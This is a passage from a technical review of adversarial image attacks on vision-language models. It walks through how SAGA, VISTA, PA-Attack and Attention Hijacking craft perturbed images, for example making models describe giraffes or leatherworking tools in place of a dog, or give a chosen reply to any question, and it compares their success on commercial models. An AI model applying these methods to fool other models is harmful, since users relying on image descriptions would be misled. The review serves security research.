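If too few candidates satisfy the limit, the attacker fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring unused regions, even if they overlap more. This exception is unavoidable when regions are large, because any two regions that each cover more than 65% of the image must have an IoU above 0.3.

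### What happens in each step

For each of the 10 steps in a block, the attacker does the following:

1. Cut a random crop covering 50% to 90% of the current region and enlarge it to the surrogates' input size.
2. Compute the cosine between the crop's vector and the target text's vector on each of the three CLIP surrogates, and average the three.
3. Move every pixel value inside the crop by one unit in the direction that raises the average.
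4. Clip any total change that exceeds 16 units back to 16.

Suppose a pixel value of 120 lies at the centre of the first region. If the region and its crops are square, every crop contains the centre, so the value can rise by one at each of the block's ten steps and reach 130. To reach its limit of 136, it has to lie in a later region too. Most values move less in one block, because the crops cover about 70% of the region on average and a typical value gets only about seven of the ten updates.

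A pixel in only one region can therefore change by at most 10 of the 16 units allowed. This helps explain why SAGA changes pixel values by about 6.9 units on average, compared with 8.1 for M-Attack in the same experiment.

The early crops are also much smaller than M-Attack's. If the first region measures 70 × 70 pixels, about a tenth of the image, a typical crop is about 59 pixels wide, and the attacker enlarges it nearly four times. The surrogates may receive only part of the dog's face, but the attack still pushes that fragment towards the entire target text, which can describe a whole scene. One of Kwak and colleagues' target texts describes two giraffes near a beige building, with rocks and trees around them. As the regions grow, the crops include more of the image, and the last stages probably work much like M-Attack.

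### How long to stay in one region

Kwak and colleagues also tried other numbers of stages and regions. The table gives average success rates on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast, with the number of steps that follows from each schedule:

| Stages | Regions per stage | Steps per region | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 42% |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 48% |
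| 30 | 3 | 3 | 46% |

The two schedules with long blocks did worst. One possible reason is that 30 steps in one region are too many. With crops covering 70% of the region, a typical pixel value would get 21 updates, but it reaches its limit after 16 in the same direction. But long blocks also mean fewer regions, so the test can't separate the two effects. In the last schedule, three steps for each of 90 regions use only 270 of the 300 steps, and SAGA's rule gives the remaining 30 to the final region, which would then receive 33.

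The best schedule varies by model. Using five regions per stage raised the success rate on Llama 4 from 44% to 46% but lowered the average across the four models.

### What SAGA takes from M-Attack

Most of SAGA's machinery comes from M-Attack, including the surrogates and the settings of the optimiser:

| | M-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Where crops come from | The whole image | One scheduled region at a time |
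| Size of each crop | 50% to 100% of the image | 50% to 90% of the region |
| What the crop must match | A target image, usually cropped | A target text |
| Surrogates | Three CLIP models | The same three |
| Steps, step size and ε | 300, 1 and 16 | The same |
| Use of an open LVLM | None | One description of the source image |

SAGA gets its attention from Qwen3-VL-8B and its gradients from CLIP. It doesn't use the target model's weights, gradients or attention maps, and the attacker doesn't need to see any of the target's answers before sending the finished image. An attacker can therefore use one altered image against several closed models. Kwak and colleagues did this with the giraffe image in the chat interfaces of four commercial models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, though a single selected image is only an illustration.

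### Success on fourteen models

For the main comparison, Kwak and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 adversarial-attack competition and resized them to 224 × 224 pixels. The target texts were captions that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote for 1,000 random images from the COCO photo collection. They sent the altered photographs to seven closed and seven open LVLMs. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, scored how closely each answer matched the target text from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

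The four baselines were X-Transfer, AnyAttack, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. SAGA had the highest success rate on all fourteen models. Averaged over them, it succeeded on 47.5% of images, compared with 40.8% for FOA-Attack, 38.9% for M-Attack and 5.6% for AnyAttack. X-Transfer never exceeded 1%. Six of the models show how much SAGA's lead varies:

| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA | Lead over better baseline | Relative gain |
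|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 44% | 45% | 59% | 14 points | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40% | 43% | 56% | 13 points | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 25% | 35% | 10 points | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 35% | 43% | 8 points | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9% | 8% | 12% | 3 points | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57% | 62% | 63% | 1 point | 2% |

The 40% gain over FOA-Attack on Gemini 3 Pro that Kwak and colleagues highlight in their abstract is relative. SAGA succeeds on 35% of the 1,000 images and FOA-Attack on 25%, a difference of about 100 images.

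Relative gains look larger when the baseline is weak. SAGA's relative gain is slightly higher on GPT-5.6 Luna than on Grok 4 Fast, but it added about 30 successes on Luna, compared with about 140 on Grok. Low rates also make the relative gain sensitive to rounding. Before rounding, Luna's rates of 9% and 12% could be 9.5% and 11.5%, a gain of 21%, or 8.5% and 12.5%, a gain of 47%.

The stage-wise attack's lead over the better baseline averages 6.6 points across the fourteen models, with a median of 5. Even with 1,000 images, its leads of one or two points on Qwen3-VL-235B, Llama 4 and LLaVA-1.5 could be due to chance, but its leads of eight points or more on five models could not plausibly be. Leading on all fourteen models is weaker evidence than fourteen independent wins would be, because each attack used the same images on every model. An attack that happened to do well on these 1,000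 pairs would probably have an advantage on many of the models at once.

Part of SAGA's lead may also come from tuning. Its default schedule did best in a test of different schedules on four models, which are also among the fourteen in the main comparison. With one region per stage, SAGA would have averaged 42% on those four, only about two points above FOA-Attack. SAGA's lead over the better baseline averages 8.5 points on these four models and 5.8 on the other ten. The 5.8-point lead is the safer estimate, and it is still a clear improvement.

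SAGA leads by 8 to 13 points on the three Gemini models, but by only one and four points on the two large Qwen3-VL models and five on Qwen3.8, which are related to the model that supplied the attention map. This pattern fits better with the map finding the main object, which matters to any model that has to describe the picture, than with it mainly revealing weaknesses peculiar to the Qwen family.

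However, the attacks in this comparison differ in more than their choice of regions. SAGA matches a target text, whereas M-Attack and FOA-Attack were designed to match a target image, and FOA-Attack needs the image's patch vectors for its local loss. Kwak and colleagues reimplemented the baselines from the official code but don't say whether they gave these attacks the COCO photographs or the captions as targets. If they used the photographs, the kind of target could have helped or hurt the baselines relative to SAGA. Image targets transferred better in AttackVLM's tests, while Cao and colleagues' results were mixed. Measuring the effect of the regions alone requires runs of SAGA that differ only in where the changes go.

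The results are also limited by the selection of models, which includes no Claude model and none from the GPT-6 family. The low success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest GPT model tested, suggests that the 67% rate on GPT-4.1 is a poor guide to success on later GPT models.

### Answering questions about the altered image

An attack aimed at descriptions might leave a model able to answer narrower questions. Kwak and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of images and questions from VQAv2, a standard question-answering test that gives partial credit when only a few of its human annotators gave the same answer. Four models answered each question twice, once with the original image and once with the altered one. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

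| Target model | Original image | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0% | 50.7% | 53.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.7% | 29.3% | 28.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.7% | 54.7% | 55.0% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.0% | 53.0% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Average | 71.3% | 46.9% | 47.3% | 44.3% |

All three attacks did substantial damage. SAGA lowered average accuracy by 27 points, M-Attack and FOA-Attack by 24 each.

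The test is much weaker evidence that SAGA is better than its rivals. Its average advantage over M-Attack is 2.7 points, and on Llama 4 it was the weakest of the three attacks. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points for a single model. Averaging over four models reduces this error only somewhat, because all four answered the same questions about the same altered images.

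The test also measures something easier than the attack's goal. If a dog photograph is altered to make the model report giraffes, and the question is what animal is in the picture, the answers "giraffe" and "horse" lower the score equally. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that the attack disrupts answers, which an untargeted attack could also do. More than half of the original accuracy remains, though some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, because many VQAv2 questions need only a yes or a no.

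### SAGA and M-Attack-V2

The other recent improvement on M-Attack is M-Attack-V2, which averages gradients over several random crops. Neither paper compares SAGA with M-Attack-V2. Kwak and colleagues' most recent baseline is FOA-Attack, and Zhao and colleagues compared M-Attack-V2 with seven other attacks.

Comparing the published success rates doesn't settle which attack is stronger. M-Attack succeeded on 87% of images against Gemini 3.8 Flash in one of Zhao and colleagues' tests but on only 31% in Kwak and colleagues', with the same perturbation budget, number of steps and step size. The two groups used different targets, judges and success thresholds. This 56-point gap is four times SAGA's largest lead in the main comparison.

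M-Attack-V2 is probably a stronger attack than SAGA as published, though the comparison is rough because the models and judging procedures differed. Nie and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on ten commercial models, and Kwak and colleagues tested SAGA on seven closed models, both with a threshold of 0.5. Both studies also tested M-Attack, which had similar averages of 36.2% in Nie and colleagues' tests and 33% in Kwak and colleagues'. M-Attack-V2 beat M-Attack by 29 points, and SAGA beat it by 10.

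It also uses more computation per step, since SAGA, like the original M-Attack, uses only one crop. An attacker could in principle combine the two improvements by averaging over ten crops inside each of SAGA's regions, but neither group tested this.

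## How much of the gain comes from attention?

SAGA's lead over M-Attack could come from its attention map, its staged schedule, its smaller early crops or possibly its use of a target text. To isolate the map's effect, Kwak and colleagues kept the schedule and changed which regions it used.

### Hotspots, random regions and coldspots

The standard version of SAGA starts from hotspots. One control used randomly chosen regions, and another used coldspots. The table sets their success rates beside M-Attack's:

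| Target model | M-Attack | Coldspots | Random regions | Hotspots (SAGA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 42% | 43% | 45% | 47% |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGA beats M-Attack by 13 points. It still wins by about 11 points with random regions and about 10 with coldspots, so more than three-quarters of the gain remains even when the attacker uses the map to pick what should be the wrong regions. On Qwen3.8 27B, SAGA gains only 5 points, compared with 3 for random regions and 1 for coldspots. The map may account for most of the gain there, but the gain is too small to divide reliably.

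The gaps between hotspots and the controls are also close to the noise. If each rate comes from 1,000 independent images, the difference between two rates near 49% has a standard error of about 2.2 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.49 \times 0.51}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

A gap needs to be about twice that size, or 4.4 points, before it is unlikely to be due to chance. All four gaps are smaller, although the 4-point gap between hotspots and coldspots on Qwen3.8 27B comes close.

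This calculation assumes the attacks used separate sets of images. If they used the same images, a paired test would be more sensitive, because it excludes images on which both attacks succeed or both fail. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacking hotspots succeeded on about 18 more images in 1,000 than attacking random regions. If the two attacks had different outcomes on 200 images, the hotspot attack alone would have succeeded on 109 and the random-region attack alone on 91, which could easily be chance. If they differed on only 60, the split would be 39 to 21, which probably isn't chance. Kwak and colleagues report neither error bars nor a paired test for these rates.

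Hotspots did best on both models, so a small benefit is more likely than none. My best estimate from the figures is two to four points.

The coldspot attack probably alters the main object too. If its stages widen as SAGA's do, the last ones include the hotspots, and the comparison mainly tests where the attack should begin. An attack that never altered the higher-attention half of the image would be a stronger test of whether high-attention regions are special, and it might do much worse.

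### How the comparison changed between versions

The February 2026 version of the paper used FOA-Attack as its "random" arm. FOA-Attack crops the image at random, but it also has a different loss and no stages, so the gain attributed to attention included the effects of those differences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGA leads FOA-Attack by 14 points, but its lead over a version of itself with random regions and the same schedule is less than 2 points.

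Another earlier version had the better control but a higher rate for SAGA. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reported 51.8% for hotspots, 47.2% for random regions and 46.2% for coldspots. The current version lowers the hotspot rate to 49% and leaves the other two unchanged. This cuts SAGA's lead over random regions from 4.6 points, about twice the standard error, to 1.8.

That earlier version also tested Qwen3-VL-235B, where hotspots reached 64.8%, random regions 62.9% and coldspots 60.5%. SAGA's current rate on this model is 63%. If the random rate still held, SAGA's advantage over random regions would be close to zero, though a rerun might also lower the rates for random regions and coldspots.

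### Changing the order

Kwak and colleagues also compared SAGA's order of regions with other orders on four target models. On Qwen3-VL-235B, SAGA's order succeeded on 63% of images and the others on 46% to 51%, a gap of at least 12 points, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the order made hardly any difference.

If a good order were the main source of SAGA's advantage, SAGA should lead by most where order matters most. These two models show the reverse:

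| Target model | Effect of order | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA | Lead over better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12 to 17 points | 57% | 62% | 63% | 1 point |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Very small | 36% | 35% | 49% | 13 points |

On Qwen3-VL-235B, the other orders did worse than M-Attack, which has no planned order. So a bad order can hurt results on this model, but with the best order tested, SAGA only matches FOA-Attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 13-point gain must come mostly from something other than order.

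A possible defence of the proposed explanation is that an order that follows the movement of attention might help most on Qwen3-VL-235B, because the attention map comes from its smaller relative, Qwen3-VL-8B, and Kwak and colleagues measured the movement in that same smaller model. But this leaves the large lead on Gemini unexplained, and it fits badly with the coldspot result. In the earlier version's test on Qwen3-VL-235B, starting from coldspots under the usual schedule lost about 4 points, far less than the 12 to 17 points lost by changing the order. If SAGA's order helped because it visited high-attention regions first, starting with low-attention ones should have lost about as many points as changing the order.

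SAGA's list of regions runs from high attention to low, but also from small areas to large ones, so rearranging it can change both. Going from small to large might help regardless of attention, because the last steps can overwrite earlier ones. SAGA ends with its widest crops, which can show the surrogates something close to the full picture that the target model will receive. If a small region comes last instead, its ten steps fit a fragment of the picture to the whole target text and can undo much of what the earlier steps did for the full picture.

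This account would explain why coldspots and random regions do nearly as well as hotspots when the schedule stays the same. It doesn't explain why order matters so little for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Separating the two accounts would take four versions of the attack, pairing a high- or low-attention start with regions that either grow or shrink. If region size is what matters, both versions with growing regions should do well.

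*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that working in stages can help without any attention map. Its method, PRAF-Attack, matches the altered image to a target image whose detail increases in three stages. The attacker first shrinks the target to 56 × 56 pixels and enlarges it again, which leaves only its coarse layout. The second stage uses 112 × 112 pixels, and the third uses the full 224 × 224. This order is meant to establish the layout before the optimisation starts to fit fine details that matter only to the surrogates.

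Removing these stages lowered PRAF-Attack's average success on five models from 81.4% to 77.6%. The drop was 7 points on Claude 4.6 and 6 on Gemini 3.1, but only 1 each on GPT-5.4 and LLaVA-1.6. With 100 image pairs, an average drop of 3.8 points is at best weak evidence that the stages help. The stages also differ from SAGA's because they change the target, while the source regions are cropped at random. They go from coarse to fine, whereas SAGA's crops go from close-ups to wide views, so the result doesn't support SAGA's ordering.

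### One hotspot or many regions

An earlier version of the SAGA paper included a simpler test of the schedule. The attacker used the same attention map but spent all the steps on a single hotspot. The table compares this with M-Attack and with the different numbers of stages and regions that Kwak and colleagues tried:

| Schedule | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
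| One hotspot throughout | 38% | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| M-Attack, random crops | 41% | 44% | 36% | 35% |
| 10 stages, 1 region each | 42% | 52% | 42% | 33% |
| 5 stages, 3 regions each | 41% | 54% | 43% | 33% |
| 30 stages, 3 regions each | 45% | 55% | 47% | 38% |
| 10 stages, 3 regions each (SAGA) | 44% | 59% | 49% | 41% |

An attack that stayed in one attention hotspot did worse than M-Attack's random crops on all four models, so knowing where attention is highest evidently helps little if the attack never leaves that region.

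The single-hotspot attack leaves most of the image unchanged, while a full schedule in any order would alter more of it. The gap between the two therefore doesn't quite isolate the contribution of sequencing, although Kwak and colleagues concluded that it does. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, random regions under SAGA's schedule reached 47.2%, 16 points above the single hotspot. Replacing the random regions with hotspots added less than 2 more points. Most of the improvement on this model therefore comes from spreading the changes over many regions, and little comes from using attention to choose them.

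The numbers of stages and regions also matter more than the map does. Going from one region per stage to three added 7 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the difference between coldspots and hotspots was 2.8 points. Kwak and colleagues suggest that one region per stage covers too little of the image, while five spread the steps over less informative or redundant regions. They also think that five stages are too coarse and that thirty leave too few steps for each region.

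The default schedule's advantage has also shrunk between versions. An earlier table listed its rates as 46% on Llama 4 Maverick, 52% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% on GPT-5 mini, one to three points above the current figures. The rates for 5 and 30 stages have not changed, so the default's average lead over 30 stages has fallen from about 3.5 points to 2, and 30 stages now do slightly better on Llama 4 Maverick.

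### Fixed and recomputed maps

The February 2026 version argued that attacks should adapt as attention changes. The current version tests this by comparing SAGA's single map, made before the attack, with maps recomputed during it. The average success rate was 47% with the fixed map and 48% with recomputed maps. Preparing an image took 81 seconds with the fixed map and 324 seconds with recomputed maps.

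For an attacker, the fixed map is clearly the better choice, because it achieves similar success with less computation. The implications for the theory are less clear. The redistribution rule predicts similar success rates, since a recomputed map would mostly select the same regions, but we would also expect them if the choice of region hardly mattered. Choosing regions at random lowers success by only about 2 points, so an updated map has little room to help. Kwak and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations by measuring how often the fixed and recomputed maps selected different regions. If the maps often differed and success stayed the same, that would favor the explanation that the choice of region matters little.

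Kwak and colleagues also drew attention maps every 60 steps during attacks. In their examples, SAGA gradually lowered attention in the first hotspot and raised it in neighbouring regions, most visibly between about steps 119 and 179, while the maps under M-Attack and FOA-Attack were more diffuse. The maps reasonably illustrate what SAGA's schedule does to attention, but they aren't evidence that the orderly shift in attention makes the attack succeed. SAGA alters the hotspot first and its surroundings later, so attention could simply be following the order of the changes to the image.

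### How much of the budget each attack uses

Kwak and colleagues argue that SAGA succeeds through better placement of its changes, since it alters the image less than its rivals do. They measure this with the budget utilisation ratio, which an earlier version called the budget saturation ratio:

$$U = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \min\left(\frac{|\delta_p|}{\epsilon},\, 1\right)$$

Here $P$ is the set of pixel values and $\delta_p$ is the change to one of them. For an attack that respects the perturbation budget, the cap of 1 has no effect, and $U$ is the average change divided by ε. The new name suits the ratio better because it doesn't measure how many values have reached their limit. When ε is 16, $U$ is 0.5 whether half the values change by 16 and the rest by 0, or every value changes by 8.

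In the published figures, the final distortion ratio is about 0.43 for SAGA, 0.51 for both M-Attack and FOA-Attack, and 0.84 for AnyAttack. The ratio rises quickly and then levels off for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, while it rises more steadily for SAGA. Kwak and colleagues interpret the fast early rise as a sign that random crops use up the budget regardless of a region's importance.

The schedule alone would produce much of this pattern. M-Attack's crops cover about three-quarters of the image on average, so a typical pixel value could receive more than 20 updates in 30 steps. SAGA spends its first 30 steps in three small regions and leaves most of the image untouched until later. Random regions of the same sizes would delay the changes just as much. If the ratios for the random and coldspot versions were also near 0.43, the lower distortion would come from the schedule rather than from attention.

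Some evidence suggests that M-Attack wastes changes, but more through their direction than through the regions it changes. Suppose each update randomly moved a pixel value up or down by one unit, and the value stayed in place whenever a step would exceed the limit. After enough updates, all 33 possible changes from −16 to 16 would be equally likely. The average size of the change would then be 8.2 units, for a ratio of 0.52. The averages for M-Attack and FOA-Attack are almost the same, at 8.1 and 8.2 units. This fits the finding of Zhao and colleagues that gradients from successive crops are nearly unrelated. Much of the distortion in these attacks may be random movement, combined with a weaker movement in a consistent direction.

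On this view, a higher ratio can be a good sign. M-Attack-V2, whose averaged gradients are more consistent, uses more of the budget than M-Attack and succeeds more often. Wang and colleagues tested both on 1,000 image pairs and six closed models, with a success threshold of 0.5, and measured average success rates of 60% for M-Attack-V2 and 43% for M-Attack. SAGA also improves on M-Attack, by a smaller margin, but uses less of the budget than M-Attack does. The ratio alone is therefore a poor measure of how well an attack chooses its changes.

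The ratio of average pixel change to the limit ε can rank two images in the wrong order of distortion, because a larger ε lowers the ratio for the same change. M-Attack-V2 changes pixel values by about 5.9 units on average with a limit of 8, so its ratio is 0.74. SAGA changes them more, by about 6.9 units, but its limit is 16, so its ratio is only 0.43.

In an earlier version of the SAGA paper, Kwak and colleagues gave a different argument that the attack's changes are well aimed. They measured how far each attack moved an image's vector in a CLIP model not used as a surrogate, and correlated this distance with the judge's similarity scores on Gemini 2.5 Flash. SAGA moved the vectors slightly less on average (0.485) than M-Attack (0.492) or FOA-Attack (0.496). Only SAGA's correlation was statistically significant, at 0.118, compared with 0.041 for M-Attack and 0.055 for FOA-Attack.

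These correlations are too weak to support much of the argument. A correlation of 0.118 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the scores. With 1,000 images, the difference between two such correlations has a standard error of roughly 0.045, so SAGA's correlation is not reliably higher than either of the others. A plain distance also ignores direction, but a targeted attack depends on moving the vector towards the target.

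SAGA still has an advantage over M-Attack and FOA-Attack, since it succeeds more often with smaller changes. A fairer test of efficiency would compare the attacks at the same average change, for example by raising SAGA's limit until its average reached M-Attack's 8.1 units. Raising the limit would probably widen SAGA's lead over M-Attack. Adding M-Attack-V2 and the random-region version of SAGA to the test would show whether the efficiency comes from consistent directions, the schedule or the attention map.

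## How else do attacks choose regions or use attention?

SAGA's attention map seems to add only a few points to its success rate, possibly because the attention comes from the wrong model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy argue that models attend to different parts of the same picture, so an attacker who relies on a surrogate's attention may alter regions that the target model hardly uses. Their attack, VISTA (Vulnerability-Informed Semantic Transfer Attacks), ranks regions by a model's answers instead of its attention. This is the attack that made three commercial models describe leatherworking tools in place of a dog.

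There is little direct evidence that differences in attention make attacks fail. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show the attention maps of ten vision encoders for a single image. The maps visibly differ, but the researchers don't measure by how much or test whether attacks transfer less well between encoders with less similar maps. When Kwak and colleagues took SAGA's map from a different LVLM, success on two open target models changed by at most four points, which suggests that such differences don't make attacks fail.

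### Choosing regions by the model's answers

To rank the regions of an image, the attacker does the following:

1. Ask the model for a neutral description of the unaltered image.
2. Cover a random patch of 32 × 32 pixels with grey, which hides about 2% of a 224 × 224 image.
3. Ask for another neutral description, ask whether the target is in the picture, and then prompt the model again in a way that suggests it is.
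4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 40 patches.

This takes 1 + 3 × 40 = 121 queries. Each patch $j$ then gets a score, which is a weighted average of four measures that each lie between 0 and 1:

| Measure | Weight | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| $D_j$ | 40% | How much the wording of the neutral description changes |
| $C_j$ | 25% | How strongly the target appears in the answer when the attacker asks about it |
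| $I_j$ | 20% | How strongly the target appears when the prompt suggests it |
| $S_j$ | 15% | How far the neutral description moves from the original subject towards the target |

If covering the dog's face gives values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the face scores 0.415. If covering some grass gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0, the grass scores 0.205, so VISTA would favour the face.

The drift score $D_j$ has the largest weight but is a crude measure. It compares three-character sequences and sets of words, so "a puppy on a lawn" counts as very different from "a dog on grass". A model can change its wording for no particular reason, and the patches' scores may be close enough for this to change their ranking. In the one image for which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report the spread, the average score was 0.210, the highest 0.246 and the standard deviation 0.013.

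VISTA next averages the scores of overlapping patches to get a value $U_k$ for each position on a grid, and squares these values to sharpen the differences:

$$r_k = \frac{U_k^2}{\sum_l U_l^2}$$

In the example image, the top patch would get about 1.4 times the share of an average one. Sinkhorn routing, a form of optimal transport, smooths these shares, and VISTA keeps the highest-ranked patches. The smoothing is weaker when a few patches stand out and stronger when the scores are even.

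The result is a map of gradient weights $G$ and a map of budgets $E$, which modify the usual update:

$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} \leftarrow \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} \odot G, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \text{clip}(\delta,\, -\epsilon E,\, \epsilon E)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-wise multiplication. With ε = 16, a pixel value where $E$ is 0.25 can change by at most 4 units. The budget map $E$ is probably more important than the gradient weights $G$. VISTA uses the momentum method of Dong and colleagues, which takes steps using only the sign of the accumulated gradient, and multiplying a gradient by a constant positive weight doesn't change its sign. The weights in $G$ can therefore matter only where they are zero or change during the attack.

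The gradients come from eight open vision encoders, which compare the altered image with a target image. VISTA gives an encoder more influence if its own attention map correlates with the answer-based map, or if its patches are close to 32 pixels wide.

### What the answer-based map adds

The attacker can put the 121 queries to either of two models. VISTA-Proxy asks an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the target model before sending the finished image. VISTA-Victim asks the target model itself, at a cost of about 15 to 21 US cents per image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested both on 100 image pairs, and also ran VISTA-Victim without its answer-based map:

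| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA without the map | 91% | 83% | 19% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Among these commercial models, VISTA clearly improves on earlier attacks only against Claude. Its best results on GPT-5 and Gemini are each one point above the strongest baseline. On Claude, its gain of 44 to 50 points over FOA-Attack is far too large to be due to chance, and it disappears when the map is removed. Attacks on other versions of Claude may not need such a map. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, which used the same lenient bar for success, M-Attack succeeded on 85% of images against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

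How the map helps is less clear. VISTA uses it to place the changes, weight the surrogates, and choose which patch vectors to match with the target image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied the smoothing, and the widest setting made the allocation nearly uniform. Success on Claude was at least 57% at every setting, so most of the gain there can't depend on putting the changes in the right places. On GPT-5, the near-uniform allocation succeeded only 57% of the time, compared with 91% without any map. Both versions should spread their changes fairly evenly, so something other than placement must explain the gap.

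A random map would be a useful control for VISTA-Proxy, as random regions were for SAGA. VISTA-Proxy reached 54% to 58% on Claude with any one of the four scores alone. Even $S_j$ alone reached 54% on Claude, but only 63% on GPT-5, well below the attack without a map. If such a poor map gives most of the gain on Claude, a random one might too.

VISTA-Proxy's success also weakens the argument that motivated the attack, which is that models rely on very different regions. If they did, a map from Qwen3-VL should help little against Claude. The attack reached 64% with that map and 62% with one from the older Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 70% with a map made from Claude's own answers. With 100 image pairs, the six-point gap between Qwen3-VL's map and Claude's could be chance. Either the map finds regions that matter to most models, or its benefit has little to do with location.

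VISTA averaged 69% on five open models, compared with 58% for FOA-Attack, and led on all five. Its extra surrogates may explain part of this lead, since they include an InternVL encoder and VISTA's largest gain, 16 points, was on InternVL3-8B.

VISTA also conveys less of the target's detail to some models. GPT-5's answers matched at least two of the target image's three keywords for 39% of VISTA-Victim's images and 63% of M-Attack's. Removing the map raised this rate from 29% to 55% on Gemini but lowered it from 28% to 4% on Claude.

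Making and using the map slows the attack. VISTA-Victim needed about 9 minutes per image and VISTA-Proxy about 6, while M-Attack needed about 1. Extra queries soon add little. On Claude, VISTA-Victim reached 59% with 20 covered patches, 70% with 40 and 71% with 120.

### Weighting an encoder's patches by attention

Attacks can also use attention to choose which parts of an encoder's output to disrupt. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has the target model's vision encoder but not its language model. This grey-box setting can arise when developers build an LVLM on a public encoder, as LLaVA's developers did with CLIP. The attack is untargeted and is meant to damage captions and answers in general.

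An attack that only pushes the patch vectors away from their original values has no particular direction to follow. Mei and colleagues found that it tends to concentrate on a few vectors, which can leave the model able to answer questions about everything else. They supply a direction by computing the vectors of 3,000 photographs, grouping the photographs into 20 clusters and averaging each cluster into a prototype. The attacker selects the prototype least similar to the source image and maximises

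$$\sum_j w_j\big[-\cos(v_j, v_j^{\text{adv}}) + \lambda\cos(v_j^{\text{adv}}, p_j)\big]$$

Here $v_j$ and $v_j^{\text{adv}}$ are the original and altered vectors for patch $j$, and $p_j$ is the prototype's vector at the same position. With $\lambda = 1$, the attack gives equal weight to moving away from the original and moving towards the prototype.

The weights $w_j$ come from the encoder's class token, the vector that summarises the whole image. If $a_j$ is this token's attention to patch $j$ at a middle layer, averaged over the heads, then

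$$w_j = \frac{e^{20a_j}}{\sum_k e^{20a_k}}$$

This favours high-attention patches only mildly. With 256 patches, the average attention is about 0.004. A patch with attention of 0.05, more than twelve times the average, gets about 2.5 times the weight of an average patch.

The attack runs for 50 steps with weights from the original image, recomputes the weights from the altered image, and then runs for another 100 steps.

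Mei and colleagues measure success by the share of a model's original benchmark score that the attack removes. At ε = 4, the attack cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for captions of COCO photographs from 115.5 to 4.1, a reduction of 96%. The average reduction was 75.1% across five datasets and three models (OpenFlamingo-9B and two versions of LLaVA-1.5). The strongest earlier encoder attack, VEAttack, achieved 68.4%, but it used 100 steps instead of 150.

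Tests of each component on LLaVA-1.5-7B show how little the initial attention weights contribute. These figures average the reductions on two captioning and two question-answering datasets:

| Version | Steps | Average score reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 100 | 76.7% |
| With attention weights | 100 | 77.4% |
| With a prototype | 100 | 79.7% |
| With both | 100 | 80.2% |
| Basic attack | 150 | 78.8% |
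| With both | 150 | 81.8% |
| With both, recomputing the weights | 150 | 83.7% |

In PA-Attack, attention weights from the original image add less than a point, with or without a prototype, while the prototype adds about three. Recomputing the weights adds another 1.9 points, mostly on questions about text in images, where the reduction rose from 81.1% to 86.3%. Recomputing attention maps made hardly any difference to SAGA, but SAGA used its maps to select rectangles of the image, while PA-Attack uses them to weight individual patch vectors.

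Newer models resisted the attack better. On Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, PA-Attack reduced scores by an average of only 38%, even with ε raised to 8. Mei and colleagues also note that the attack tends to fail on questions the language model can answer from general knowledge. If a user asks about the colour of a zebra, the model may answer "black and white" however badly the attack has damaged the visual information.

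### Making the image outweigh the question

An attacker can also try to change the attention itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attention Hijacking*, aiming to make one altered image produce the same reply whatever the user asked. Their attack, unlike SAGA and VISTA, assumes full white-box access to the target model.

Their starting point is an end-to-end attack that raises the probability of each token $y_t$ of a chosen reply:

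$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}} = \sum_t -\log P(y_t \mid x_{\text{adv}}, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question. The attacker supplies the correct earlier tokens of the reply at every position, which avoids generating a whole answer at each step. An image optimised in this way often fails when the question changes.

Wang and colleagues looked at attention in InternVL-2.5-8B to find out why. During the attack, some heads in the middle layers shifted their attention from the question to the image. With new questions, this pattern persisted when the attack still worked and broke down when it failed. They therefore added a penalty that applies whenever attention to the image is too low:

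$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{l,h,t} \max\left(0,\; r - \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{image}}^{\,l,h,t}}{\bar{A}_{\text{text}}^{\,l,h,t} + \tau}\right)^2$$

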